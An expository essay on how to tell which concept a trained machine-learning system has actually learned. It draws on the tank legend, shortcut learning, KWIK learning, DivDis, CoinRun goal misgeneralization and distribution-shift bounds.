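# Whether introspection or inspection reveals the concepts an AI system has learned

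## What it means for a system to have learned a concept

Machine-learning systems learn from examples how to sort cases. The trainers supply, say, photographs with and without tumours, together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers match. Nobody writes down the rule the system ends up following, and it may not be the rule the trainers had in mind. Such a rule is a concept. Knowing which concept a system has learned means knowing which cases the rule includes and what in those cases the system responds to.

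The usual illustration is a story about tanks. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on AI safety, gives this version. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone, and trained the network on 100 of them. It classified the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

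Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source for the tank story, and there probably isn't one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the retellings, traces printed versions back to 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, already called the story a "legend". The versions disagree on most details, including the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this. The best candidate for the project discussed in the talk is one that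 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in 1964. Neither their paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure, and they processed their photographs with an operation that removes absolute brightness.

Failures of this type do happen. The same essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of which pixels influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token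 visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

In each case, the intended concept (tank, insect species, pneumonia) differs from the learned concept (weather, bubbles, hospital). A learned concept that agrees with the intended one on the training examples but not in general is a shortcut. The Dreyfus brothers pointed out that one can say either that the tank network failed to generalise, or that it had been using a different definition all along and the new photographs revealed the difference. The second description is more useful here because it raises the question of which definition the network had learned, which someone could have asked before the Pentagon's tests.

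### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values, and the output is a number that people read as the probability that the image shows, say, a tank. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. The training procedure computes how far each answer is from the correct label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples. The procedure uses only pixel values and labels, without reference to tanks themselves, and any set of weights that reduces the error meets its criterion.

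Developers train a language model the same way, using text. The input is a passage cut into words and word fragments, the output is a probability for every possible next fragment, and the label is the fragment that came next in the original. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers. In this later stage they try to teach it concepts such as "harmful request", and the scores serve the same purpose as the labels in the tank network's training.

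The network computes many intermediate values, called activations, between its input and its output. These change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. If some combination of activations rises and falls with the brightness of an input photograph, the network represents brightness, though it may not use brightness to reach its answer.

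The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples came. The test distribution is the wider range on which people will use or judge the system. It differs from what engineers often call a "test set", which is a random share of the original data that they keep back from training. The 100 spare photographs in the story were a test set in that sense, so they came from the training distribution. Statistical theory gives some assurance about new cases from the training distribution, but Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees exist in the general case when new cases come from a different distribution.

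### Why a perfect score does not settle the question

A network can sort pictures correctly without having learned the concept we expect, as Geirhos and colleagues showed with a small example. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore sort the pictures perfectly, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position. Testing the network on more pictures made the same way can't show which rule it learned, because all three give the same answers. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position.

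Bad data alone doesn't explain these errors, because two networks with the same training often go wrong in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes details like the starting weights. The networks in a set scored about equally well on held-back data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The training data and the score did not determine which concept a network learned, and the outcome depended on something close to chance.

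The question of which concept a system learned is therefore about one particular trained network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes an arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models, and that another training run could produce a model that works quite differently inside. An answer established for one version may not hold for a retrained one.

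### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky told the tank story to make a larger argument. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and hard-wiring the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that powerful would recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake crude imitations for real ones.

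Yudkowsky distinguishes telling two things apart from putting them in the right category. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can detect that a molecular smiley is not identical to a human face, but the picture alone doesn't determine whether the smiley counts as a smile. Suppose the training examples are smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars. A rule that includes only human smiles and a rule that also includes molecular ones would both label every example correctly, because no molecular smiley was among them. Which rule the system learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to settle on some rules over others that fit equally well. The correct rule is the one that matches what the people who labelled the examples wanted.

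A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides those images into members and non-members, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of examples rules out some of these concepts but leaves an enormous number that fit the examples.

The count shows only that labels alone cannot pick out the intended concept, and it applies equally to every learner, including the ones that work. How often inductive bias leads a learner to something close enough is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car detector trained on one photograph collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another. That is a large loss, but a network that had learned only the weather would have done far worse. The essay also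 argues that the exact failure in the story is unlikely today because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained on a million or more varied pictures.

Hibbard's reply still does not answer the objection, because sharper perception gives a system more features from which to build a rule, and the labels do not determine which features it uses.

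The concept that trainers intend to teach can also be incomplete. In Yudkowsky's example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine decide whether to end life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody who labelled those pictures would have had to think about such a case. If the trainers have not decided how the concept applies to a case, examining the network cannot show whether its concept matches theirs in that case.

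### Three tests of an answer

Suppose someone claims to know which concept a system has learned. The claim should pass three tests:

1. Prediction: it correctly predicts what the system does on new cases where the rival concepts disagree.
2. Intervention: changing the system's internal representation of the concept changes its behaviour accordingly.
3. Range: it holds across the test distribution, including the unfamiliar parts.

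An experiment with parentheses shows why one test cannot replace another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all one million training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that they pair up in the proper order. The string "(())" passes both rules, and "(()" fails both. The string ")(" passes only the counting rule, and the researchers kept strings like it out of training.

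All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, one group of networks followed the counting rule and another largely followed the nesting rule. A small third group used a cruder heuristic, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. That heuristic would score only about 75% on familiar strings, so these networks must have applied it only to unfamiliar ones. The range test is needed because their answers on familiar strings could not have revealed the heuristic.

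The researchers also inspected the networks' attention heads, which determine how much a transformer draws on each position in the string. In some networks, certain heads tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads, identified using only familiar strings, were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, so inspection helped predict their behavior. The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. As expected, this made networks with one type of head follow the nesting rule less well, but it made networks with another type follow it better. The second type had been interfering with the rule even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it.

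Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is a worthwhile goal even when the intervention test fails. That seems right for someone who only needs to know what a system will do, but predicting behaviour is not enough to support a claim about what the system responds to, which is half of what "concept" means here. Their predictions also relied on comparing hundreds of small networks with known rival rules, and a person with one large deployed system has neither the set of networks nor the known rules.

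Interventions can also mislead when they are run only on familiar cases. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which could have suggested that the attention heads hardly mattered. But its effects on familiar strings were only weakly correlated with its effects on unfamiliar ones (0.24).

The range test is the hardest to pass because nobody can try every case. If a claim holds in 1,000 cases drawn at random from the test distribution, one can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases in that distribution. But people usually can't sample from that distribution before deployment.

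### When there is no short rule to find

A system may not follow a rule that fits in a sentence, though the discussion so far assumes that it does. Ilievski and colleagues list several forms that a concept can take in people and machines: a definition, a typical example to compare new cases with, a stored collection of examples, or a probability distribution. A network that sorts photographs by their resemblance to thousands of earlier ones has learned a concept in the sense used here, since it includes some cases and excludes others, but "it detects tanks" and "it detects clouds" may both be only rough summaries of that concept. A network might also combine brightness and shape, relying on brightness only when the shape is unclear.

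In the parentheses experiment, the networks fell into fairly distinct groups, one per rule. But those networks were tiny and their task had crisp rules, so it would be rash to expect a large language model's concept of harm to be as clear-cut. A good answer to which concept such a model has learned will often be an approximate description, along with how often it matches the model's behaviour and where it fails.

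Evidence about which concept a system has learned can come from three sources. Comparing the training examples with the test distribution can at best show which plausible concepts fit the examples (an inductive ambiguity) and which new cases would distinguish them, but not which concept the system learned. Asking the system, if it can answer in words, can at best reveal a rule that nobody had thought to look for, provided that the internal process behind its behaviour also causes its answer. Inspecting its activations and representations can at best identify what the system responds to and confirm this by intervention, for the inputs on which someone has tried it.

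## Finding the concepts that the training examples leave open

Someone who has the training examples can begin before touching the system, by working out which concepts those examples fail to separate. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the concepts that fit every training example.
2. Find cases on which the listed concepts disagree.
3. Ask a person who knows the task to label those cases. The labels show which concept the trainers intended.
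4. Run the system on the same cases. Its answers show which of the listed concepts it learned.

Labelling the new cases and adding them to the training data may well improve the next network, but it reveals nothing about the one already in use.

### Four rules for a tank detector

In a constructed version of the tank story, the training data are 500 sunny photographs with tanks and 500 cloudy ones without. If we describe a photograph only by whether it contains a tank and whether the sun is out, there are four kinds of photograph, and the training data include two of them. A rule that fits the data must output "yes" for sunny photographs with tanks and "no" for cloudy ones without. It can output either answer for each of the other two kinds, so four rules fit perfectly.

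Suppose that on the test distribution 10% of photographs show a tank in sunshine, 30% a tank under cloud, 25% a sunny scene without a tank and 35% a cloudy scene without one. If the trainers meant "tank", the four rules fare as follows:

| Rule | Tank under cloud | Sunny, no tank | Errors on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | yes | no | 0% |
| Sunny | no | yes | 55% |
| Tank and sunny | no | no | 30% |
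| Tank or sunny | yes | yes | 25% |

No two rows have the same pair of answers, so one photograph of each unseen kind is enough to tell all four rules apart. If the person answers "yes" to the cloudy tank and "no" to the sunny empty scene, and the network outputs "no" for both, then the trainers wanted a tank detector but the network learned "tank and sunny". It will miss three quarters of the tanks and never raise a false alarm. An engineer who looked only at its overall accuracy of 70% might mistake it for a mediocre tank detector that needed more training.

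Two photographs are enough only if the network follows one of the four rules exactly. A real network might recognise some tanks under cloud and miss others, so it is better to test it on many photographs. A "no" may also mean that the network failed to make out the tank. It helps to photograph the same tank from the same spot in both kinds of weather, because if the network finds the tank in sunshine but misses it under cloud, it is responding to the weather or to something that changes with it.

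With ten yes-or-no features instead of two, and still only two kinds of photograph in the training data, 2^1,022 rules would fit. Nobody could list them all, so in practice the list contains the concepts that somebody finds plausible, and the procedure can miss a concept that nobody thought of.

### Version spaces and inductive ambiguity

In learning theory, the version space is the set of candidate rules that agree with every label so far. In the tank example, there are 16 possible rules for labelling the four kinds of photograph. The training data cover two of those kinds and cut the rules to four. Another thousand photographs of the same two kinds would not rule out any more, but a labelled cloudy tank cuts the four to two, and a labelled sunny scene without a tank then leaves one.

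Real networks rarely fit every example, so Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used a looser set, made up of all the functions whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. That set is still infinite, so they took an unlabelled sample from the test distribution and counted two functions as the same if they gave the same answer on every item. This doesn't affect predictions on that sample, but it can merge concepts that respond to different things. For example, if tanks and tracks in the mud always appear together in the sample, a tank detector and a track detector count as the same function.

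It would help if the system could find these concepts itself. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted a classifier that could detect that its training set contained no tanks of a certain type on cloudy days and ask its user about them, but only when necessary.

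Taylor and colleagues went through several partial answers. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability for each setting of its parameters instead of committing to one. If one of its variables stands for how much light levels matter, it will be unsure about the photographs whose labels depend on that, but getting the right variables is hard. Neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one about 95% of the time, so ambiguous cases tend to get several labels. This guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically similar to the old ones, and Taylor and colleagues were concerned with settings where even a single error could do great harm.

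Active learning comes closer to finding the concepts that the training examples leave open. An active learner chooses which cases a person should label, such as those on which the rules consistent with the labels so far disagree. But most of its guarantees assume either very simple rules or test cases from a distribution that the learner can sample. Taylor and colleagues imagined an enemy who discovers the tank detector and starts disguising its tanks. The test distribution then depends on the system's own behaviour, so the guarantees no longer apply.

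### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

One framework does without the assumption about the test distribution. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a type of learning that people usually call KWIK, after the title. The learner starts with a set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. An opponent picks the inputs one at a time and may pick the most awkward ones. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", and after an "I don't know" it observes the true output, possibly with some noise. A KWIK learner must meet two conditions:

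- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the truth.
- The number of times it answers "I don't know" never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

It is hard to meet both the accuracy condition and the bound, though a learner could meet the first alone by always answering "I don't know" and the second alone by always guessing.

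When H is finite and the labels are noise-free, a simple algorithm works. The learner keeps the version space. When all the remaining rules agree on an input, it gives their answer. When they disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the label and deletes every rule that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" deletes at least one wrong rule and the correct rule always survives, so the learner gives this answer at most |H| − 1 times. For the four tank rules the bound is three, but two are always enough.

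The bound can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. In an example from the paper, one of a bar's regulars starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The learner therefore has to decline to predict at most 89 times, and every prediction it does make is correct.

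The approach can also work when H is infinite. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a traveller on a network of roads, where the cost of each road is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of three known features. After one trip the traveller knows that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Ordinary regression might choose the weights (1, 1, 1), which fit both costs, and a traveller who trusted them would keep taking the same route although a cheaper one exists. A KWIK learner works out that a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, and that the data do not determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1). The traveller can learn that cost by trying the road. This is a small, exact case of inductive ambiguity identification, because the algorithm separates what the examples determine from what they leave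 open.

The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is in H. Suppose H contained only "sunny" and "tank or sunny". Both rules answer "yes" to a sunny scene without a tank, so the learner would wrongly answer "yes" with no sign of doubt. Taylor and colleagues also noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules, not for neural networks.

KWIK is a way to build a learner, so it cannot be applied directly to a network that has already learned one rule. But an investigator can use the same process of elimination from outside the network, by treating the network's answers as the labels and deleting the listed concepts that disagree with them. The network may have learned any of the concepts that remain. If none remain, the learned concept was not on the list.

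### Questions that eliminate few rules

A common method in active learning is to request labels for the cases closest to the classifier's current boundary, where it is least certain. This can fail badly when the classifier has learned the wrong concept. Suppose a classifier meant to detect tanks in photographs sorts them by brightness instead. Its boundary lies at medium brightness, so the method selects half-lit pictures, some of which may be little more than grey noise. The person labelling them sees no tank and answers "no" each time, and the classifier raises its brightness threshold. The method never selects a picture of a tank under heavy cloud, because the classifier is confident about dark pictures. More labels chosen this way will make the brightness threshold more precise, but they won't correct the concept.

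Choosing cases on which different rules disagree avoids this trap, but the system must still decide which disagreements are worth a person's time. The tank photographs may also differ from the others in season, altitude, camera and time of day. A system that doesn't know what people care about could ask about all of these before asking about tanks.

Another objection, raised by Jessica Taylor, is that this method may need too many questions. In the best case, each question eliminates half the remaining rules, so 20 questions are enough for a million rules. But suppose the version space contains the correct rule and, for each possible photograph, a rule that differs from it only on that photograph. Each question then eliminates at most one wrong rule. Very general sets of rules, such as all computer programs, contain families like this. One might favour the correct rule because it has a shorter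 description than the versions with exceptions, though Taylor did not claim to know that this would work.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a formal example of the same difficulty in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Each rule in their example accepts exactly one of the 2^n strings of n binary digits. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" 2^n − 1 times before it can be sure which string that is. A learner allowed one mistake never has to answer "I don't know", because it can predict "no" every time until its one error reveals the string.

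They show that a learner can make this trade with any finite set of rules. If only a few rules disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority's answer. If many do, it answers "I don't know". A mistake then leaves only the few rules that disagreed, and an "I don't know" always removes a substantial number of rules. With |H| rules and no mistakes allowed, the learner answers "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. Allowing one mistake lowers this bound to about √(2|H|), and allowing k mistakes lowers it to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million rules, the bound is 999,999 with no mistakes, about 1,414 with one and 300 with two.

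For most purposes, a rule that differs from "tank" on a single photograph is a tank detector, and an investigator can ignore the difference. The difference becomes a problem when it affects the one decision that matters, and the learner can't control when its permitted mistake occurs.

### Training classifiers to disagree

The list of concepts is the weakest part of the procedure, since it depends on what people think of. One way to extend the list is to train several networks and look for cases where they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks which differ only in their random seeds can behave differently on new cases. But such networks also tend to learn the simplest feature that works, so they may all learn the same shortcut.

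Lee and colleagues designed a method, DivDis, that pushes the classifiers apart. They train one network with several output "heads", each of which is a separate classifier. The training procedure minimises this sum:

Σ (error of each head on the labelled examples) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled test cases) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance in each head's answers)

The λs are adjustable weights. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because two heads that gave opposite answers on every test case could both be relying on brightness, with one reversed. Their mutual information would be as high as possible, so the penalty would discourage this. It pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers, which usually requires different features. The last term stops a head from giving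 the same answer to everything.

To choose between the heads, the researchers ask a person to label the few unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, then keep the head with the most correct answers. They also mapped which part of an image influenced each head. When each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a single training image was enough to pick the right head.

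The hardest tests of DivDis resemble the tank story. In one, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared against water and every landbird against land. With two heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the group where it did worst. An ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between the networks raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to classify the photographs by the bird. On this task and a similar one with faces, DivDis with 4 labelled test cases did better than two other methods with 128.

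DivDis did less well on the ordinary version of the face task, where the shortcut is imperfect. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels that identified the groups, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy. DivDis also needs unlabelled cases from the test distribution, which may not exist before deployment.

In the tank example, two heads would tend towards "tank" and "sunny", because that pair has the least mutual information on the test distribution of any pair among the four rules (about 0.02 bits, against 0.07 for the next pair). "Tank and sunny" would therefore not appear on the list. But "tank" and "sunny" disagree on exactly the cloudy tanks and the sunny scenes without tanks, and running a deployed network on those photographs would reveal that it follows "tank and sunny". For diagnosing an existing system,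 the cases that DivDis finds may be more useful than the classifiers it trains.

### The moved coin

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. An agent that learns to get the coin therefore earns the same reward in every training level as one that learns to go to the right-hand end.

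In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. Only the competent failure is good evidence about which concept the agent learned, for the same reason that a photograph is a poor test if the tank in it is hidden too well.

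The raw success rate is misleading here because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may just mean that the trained agent avoids obstacles better.

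"Run to the end" was still ambiguous because the training levels all end at a wall, so the agent might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right". But the network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different shortcuts, and neither tracked the coin.

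When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level produced agents that could find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained agents to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large. They had partly learned "go to the corner" even though it no longer fitted all the training examples. So an unambiguous training set does not guarantee that a system learns the intended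 concept, and it is still necessary to test the system on cases where that concept and the alternative lead to different behavior.

Another of their games suggests that the list should include concepts that fit only approximately. Agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, including the useless ones. "Collect keys" had never matched the reward exactly, so a list of only the rules that fit perfectly would have left it out.

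In a last variant, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted, which can't be determined from the training.

### Ambiguous tasks for language models

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. These examples can be just as ambiguous as a training set. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of how models handle this ambiguity. The model must label sentences X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could explain its label. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location, and X could stand for either.

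In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences, one from each class, and then labelled a third. The two examples did not show which feature determined the label. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close. Models of similar size without that training and smaller models with it did poorly.

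When the instruction withheld the feature, people scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The exception was the negation task ("may" against "may not"), on which they scored 100%. The researchers suggest that negation is especially salient to people, who settle on it without being told. This helps when the salient concept is the intended one, but it also suggests that trainers may not notice when their own examples allow a less obvious reading.

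In a second experiment, people and models saw up to 20 examples and were told the right answer after each one. The best model did better than the human participants, who may have been tired or distracted. All the models did much worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples determine the feature and makes no errors after that.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned a model that had no human-feedback training, using only 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. It matched the best model on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning is more likely to still apply, and it suggests that a model learns to handle ambiguity from examples in which ambiguity arises and is then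 resolved.

AmbiBench has only two candidate features per task and doesn't let the model answer that the examples leave the task open. A high score shows that a model can identify the intended concept once it has enough evidence, but not that it would detect when evidence is missing, as inductive ambiguity identification requires.

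## Comparing the training data with the cases the system will meet

Cases from the test distribution are often easy to get long before anyone has labelled them. A hospital that is considering a pneumonia detector already has thousands of its own X-rays, and it can compare them with the detector's training X-rays before a radiologist looks at any of them. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Mix training cases with cases from the test distribution, and train a new classifier to tell them apart.
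2. Find the groups of cases that the classifier confidently assigns to the test distribution.
3. Describe each group in words.
4. Have a person label a sample from each group.
5. Run the original system on those samples and compare its answers with the labels.

The first three steps need neither labels nor access to the system.

### Telling two sets of cases apart

Training a classifier in this way is a form of two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two samples came from the same distribution. If they did, no classifier will do better than chance, on average, on cases it hasn't seen. The investigator therefore trains the classifier on part of the mixture and scores it on the rest. With 1,000 held-back cases, half from each source, the score would exceed 52.6% by chance only about one time in twenty.

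In the four-rule tank example, the training and test distributions differ mostly in how the features combine, so comparing one feature at a time would miss most of the difference. Each feature's frequency is fairly similar in the two distributions. Tanks appear in 50% of the training photographs and 40% of the test photographs, and sunshine appears in 50% and 35%. But every training photograph shows either a tank in sunshine or a cloudy scene without a tank. A classifier that uses both features can therefore assign every cloudy scene with a tank and every sunny scene without one to the test distribution, and everything else to the training distribution. It classifies all the training photographs and 55% of the test photographs correctly, for an average of 77.5%.

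The training data alone could not have shown how much this matters. If a kind of case is absent from 1,000 random training examples, we can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 0.3% of the training distribution, but it may still make up half of the test distribution. The two missing kinds of tank photograph make up 55% of the test distribution. A small number of unlabelled test cases can reveal such missing kinds, since 300 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a kind that makes up 1% of the test distribution.

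A classifier can also succeed for reasons that don't matter. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which of three American hospital systems had produced a chest X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and for a typical NIH image, most of the regions were each enough to identify the source. A network can probably tell most pairs of hospitals apart, so a high score is weak evidence that a pneumonia detector will fail at the new hospital. A score near 50% is also inconclusive, because a stronger classifier might have found a difference.

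### From a difference to a test

To find the groups, an investigator can take the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the test distribution and cluster them by their representations in a network. Cloudy tanks and sunny empty scenes would probably form separate clusters. If some test cases are already labelled, a program can also search for clusters in which the system makes unusually many errors. The investigator then needs to check those clusters on fresh cases, because a high error rate can arise by chance. For example, if the system is wrong 10% of the time everywhere and the program examines 100 clusters of 20 cases each, about four clusters will have an error rate of 25% or more.

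A person can describe a cluster by looking at it. A language model can also do this. Given samples of the training data and of the cases the system will meet, as text, captions or images, it proposes statements that are true of one set more often than the other. The investigator then checks each statement on held-back cases. "A tank under cloud" fits 30% of the test photographs and none of the training photographs. "The sky is overcast" is also a real difference, but it fits 65% of the test photographs and 50% of the training photographs, so it is a much poorer guide to what is missing from the training data.

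Some differences are hard to put into words, and people may overlook others that are easy to describe. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays, and it made no errors on 6,254 images. The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

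Sorting the cases into groups makes labelling more efficient. If the system makes no errors on 50 labelled cases from a group, one can be 95% confident that its error rate in that group is below about 6%. Labelling cases at random would take about 5,000 labels to find 50 cases from a group that makes up 1% of the test distribution. *Discriminative Active Learning* (2019) applies similar reasoning to training, where the aim is to make the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones as closely as possible.

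### How much error a gap allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the damage that a difference between distributions can do. For any rule h in a set H of candidate rules:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Here d is the HΔH-divergence. Half of d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on the training distribution and how often they disagree on the test distribution. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any single rule in H, meaning its error on the training distribution plus its error on the test distribution.

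To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule with the lowest joint error. On the test distribution, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than on the training distribution, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For the tank photographs, H is the set of four rules. "Tank" and "sunny" never disagree on the training distribution and disagree on 55% of the test distribution. No pair's disagreement rate changes more between the two distributions, so ½d is 0.55. "Tank" is always right, so λ is 0. The bound for any of the four rules is therefore 0 + 0.55 + 0 = 0.55, and the "sunny" rule attains it. The bound is just as high for a network that learned "tank" and makes no errors, because the calculation covers every rule the network might have learned.

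The classifier from the two-sample test can estimate the divergence if it can represent any disagreement between two rules in H. Half the divergence is then 1 minus the sum of the best such classifier's two error rates. In the tank example, the classifier misclassifies none of the training photographs and 45% of the test photographs, so half the divergence is again 0.55.

But no one can estimate λ without labels from the test distribution. It will be large if the two sources label similar cases differently. Zech and colleagues suspected some inconsistency of this kind in their own data. X-rays from Mount Sinai were labeled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels for the other two hospital systems were stricter. Comparing the images would not have revealed this difference in labeling.

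The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from samples:

4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

m is the number of unlabelled cases from each distribution, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. The four tank rules have a VC dimension of 2 because together they give every combination of answers for a cloudy tank and a sunny empty scene. With D = 10 and m = 1,000, the extra term is already above 1.5, although no error rate can exceed 1. For a large neural network, the theorem is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for calculating a bound on the error.

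### Declining to answer

A system could instead refuse to answer in the gap. A selective classifier does this by abstaining on some cases. KWIK learners also abstain, but they receive their cases one at a time, and in that setting some very simple rules are impossible to learn. One example is an interval on a line, where the answer is "yes" between two unknown numbers and "no" elsewhere. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found that the problem becomes easier if the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test cases before deciding where to abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

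1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training cases.
2. Search H for a rule that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the test cases.
3. Abstain on every case where that rule and h disagree.
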